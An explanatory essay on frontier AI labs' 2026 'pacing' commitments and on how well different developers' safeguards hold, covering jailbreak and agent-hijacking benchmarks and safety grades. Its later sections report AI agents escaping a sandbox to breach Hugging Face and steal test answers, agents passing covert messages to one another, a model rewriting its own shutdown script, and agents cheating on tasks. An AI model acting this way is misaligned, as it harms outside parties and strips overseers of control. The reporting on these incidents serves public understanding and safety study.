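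Altman told ABC in 2023 that he would push a button to slow AI down, and in September 2026 he began to argue for slowing it. He and Amodei called this pacing, meaning slowing the development of the most capable models, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Altman told staff at a companywide meeting that OpenAI might do this, possibly with several other labs. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says he hoped rivals would follow but acknowledged that some might not agree. The less careful developers he had warned about in 2023 had become an obstacle to slowing down.

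On 12 September he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Dario Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the companies could hold safety talks. The legal risk was real, and by 21 September Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) had reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at their subscribers' expense.

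Altman took a different position from Amodei on 14 September. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He meant confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, which he thought justified shifting attention to safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The headline on Constantin's report presented this as a promise not to wait for Congress "to slow down AI", which is a larger commitment. The specific new step Altman described was to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any run that OpenAI expected to increase capability significantly. This requirement might or might not delay a run.

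OpenAI did slow down by itself at least once. The company says that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". It didn't need anyone's agreement for that, for the safety cases or for letting evaluators in, but the rest of its programme depended on other people. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, led by the United States.

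Anthropic took its most concrete step on its own on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei had previously called for 60 days.

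Olle Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, found the 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. Amodei himself presented the wait as a small first step. He looked to legislation binding every American developer, and to coordination with China, for anything longer.

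OpenAI and Anthropic both showed that a leading developer can slow down for a while without waiting for its rivals. Outsiders can more easily hold Anthropic to its commitments because they specify lengths of time. OpenAI paused in response to something that had already gone wrong.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to commit to the same. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

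Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that the rules must be shared, because otherwise cautious labs would fall behind. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

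## Did other developers leave out the limits, and did OpenAI keep its own?

Altman was right that other developers would release capable models with weaker limits than OpenAI's. He also assumed that OpenAI would be the careful one, which has proved less accurate. By the summer of 2026, outside experts rated one rival as safer than OpenAI, and OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into another company.

### Rivals whose models refuse less

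The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. One of the comparison's 19 benchmarks combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

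CAISI also tested the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

A jailbreak is only needed where there is a limit to get round, so the 94% measures how easily DeepSeek's limits could be bypassed and doesn't show that DeepSeek left them out. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, so the tests didn't include any filters on DeepSeek's own online service. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also announced the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous", and a neutral laboratory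 wouldn't usually present a finding that way. Both are reasons for some caution, but neither seems likely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

Some American rivals have weak safeguards too. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could break the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held.

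Newer models from OpenAI and Google look closer together. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan isn't entirely disinterested, since one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but FAR.AI's test pointed the same way.

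### Limits that users can remove

A developer's care matters less with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and alter them. Even if the company trains the model to refuse, users can remove the refusals. Altman's warning about people who don't "put" limits on their models doesn't quite cover limits that were put in and later removed. That possibility is also awkward for OpenAI, because its gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's comparison, is open-weight.

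In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But when the requests didn't sound malicious, it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

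CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, and GLM-5.2 without any. That is a fair test of the downloaded model, but not of Z.ai's own service. CAISI treated the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it had tried only prompts and hadn't removed any of the model's training.

A few weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one should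 be harder to attack.

Open-weight models also vary widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. In December 2026 the testing company Arena took 735 such requests from real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and tried each one five times on each of 15 open-weight models working as agents. The models complied in about 15% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate, at 8.4%. Arena didn't test any closed models, so its results can't show whether OpenAI's limits are stricter.

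The most capable open-weight models are slightly behind OpenAI's best. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured a similar lag on cyber tasks for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. These measurements suggest that Altman's "limited amount of time" is roughly the half a year between a given ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one whose limits anyone can remove.

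On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for a model's use online and its open-weight release, as ChinaTechNews reports in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. Like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy makes a developer's caution depend partly on what its rivals have released.

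The policy came about a week after the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so in 12% of tests with the provider's guardrails and 40% without them, and people who download the weights don't get those guardrails.

Criminals have also sold chatbots that are meant to have no limits at all. WormGPT, which its seller advertised on hacking forums for writing fraudulent emails, appeared within four months of Altman's interview. It fulfils his prediction more literally than any other example, but it is probably not the most important one. Its maker reportedly built it on an older open-weight model much weaker than GPT-4. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that later versions ran on Grok and on a model from the French company Mistral, both of which their developers had built with some limits.

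### Is OpenAI the careful one?

Refusal tests cover only part of what makes a developer careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more, including testing before release, protection for whistleblowers and plans for keeping control of future systems. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

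| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

OpenAI ranks second, which supports Altman's view of most of his competitors. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, with OpenAI ahead only in risk assessment. Altman warned about rivals that would do less than OpenAI but didn't mention that one might do more. If the ranking is right, OpenAI is itself less careful than Anthropic.

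The column for current harms is the closest measure of the limits Altman had in mind, because it includes benchmarks of how models respond to harmful requests. Z.ai and Alibaba, both Chinese, score just behind OpenAI in that column and well ahead of Meta. That doesn't fit the press accounts that recast his "other people" as hostile states.

The index has some biases. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one indicator credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another credits them for answering the institute's own survey. Companies that publish little score badly, and the institute admits it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. This probably lowers the grades of DeepSeek and Mistral, which didn't answer the survey. It explains less about why Anthropic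 scored higher than OpenAI, since both answered the survey and publish a lot.

OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ in the previous edition. The reviewers wanted it to end its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. Some of the companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did.

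### Testing and the lawsuits

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent months testing GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could well be true, but automated tests are best at finding problems people have already thought of.

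The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card like GPT-4's. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. Requiring system cards only for frontier models is reasonable if OpenAI applies the rule strictly, but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also accuse OpenAI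 of misleading consumers about its safety, and they want penalties, damages and changes to the product.

OpenAI answered that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Altman made much the same comparison with other developers in 2023, and OpenAI was now using it as a defence. The comparison may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the allegations, because a chatbot can have better protections than its rivals and still help someone plan a shooting.

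The lawsuits don't establish that ChatGPT is worse than other chatbots. ChatGPT is the most popular, so it would attract more complaints even if it were safer than average. But its alleged help with mass shootings closely resembles what Jarvis asked about in her question about the bomb. If the states can prove that allegation, the limit Altman described to her failed in OpenAI's own product.

### When the agents broke out

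On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems. The company didn't know whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the agent broke in to cheat on a test by stealing the answers.

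The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a software storage tool inside OpenAI's network, used it to reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face. The research model did most of this.

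OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, its agents started using the same storage tool to leave messages for one another, which nobody had intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a message board that was wiped and then rebuilt. In early July, agents compromised the tool and caused an outage.

OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it reflects badly on OpenAI, because the company had the right kind of safeguard and didn't have it working where its most capable model was running. In this case, OpenAI itself left off some of the limits, for an ordinary technical reason, and another company suffered the consequences.

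Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the agent had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the agent simply cheated. This is a useful correction to the headlines about a "rogue" AI, but it makes the problem look more ordinary without making it smaller. An agent can do serious damage without rebelling if it treats breaking into a stranger's computers as an acceptable way to finish a task.

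In 2023 Altman reassured Jarvis that the model "waits until someone gives it an input." That was technically still true of the agents in July 2026, since OpenAI had given them a test. But people could now predict little of what the agents would do from the input. Refusal, the limit behind the 2023 warning, did not help because nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. Preventing the attack would have required limits on what the agents could access and do, and someone monitoring them closely enough to stop them.

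In Arena's test, some models that eventually refused a dangerous request had already taken an action. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words.

Developers have begun to measure this kind of conduct separately. Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. These results suggest OpenAI's later models behave better, although 25 test scenarios can't rule out another break-in by a very capable agent with a hard task.

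OpenAI responded to the breach with plans for tighter network controls, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and more alignment training. Its pause in September followed a separate escape.

OpenAI's rivals had similar failures, including Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, note that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities and have admitted what went wrong, whereas a developer that did neither would have no such incidents on its record.
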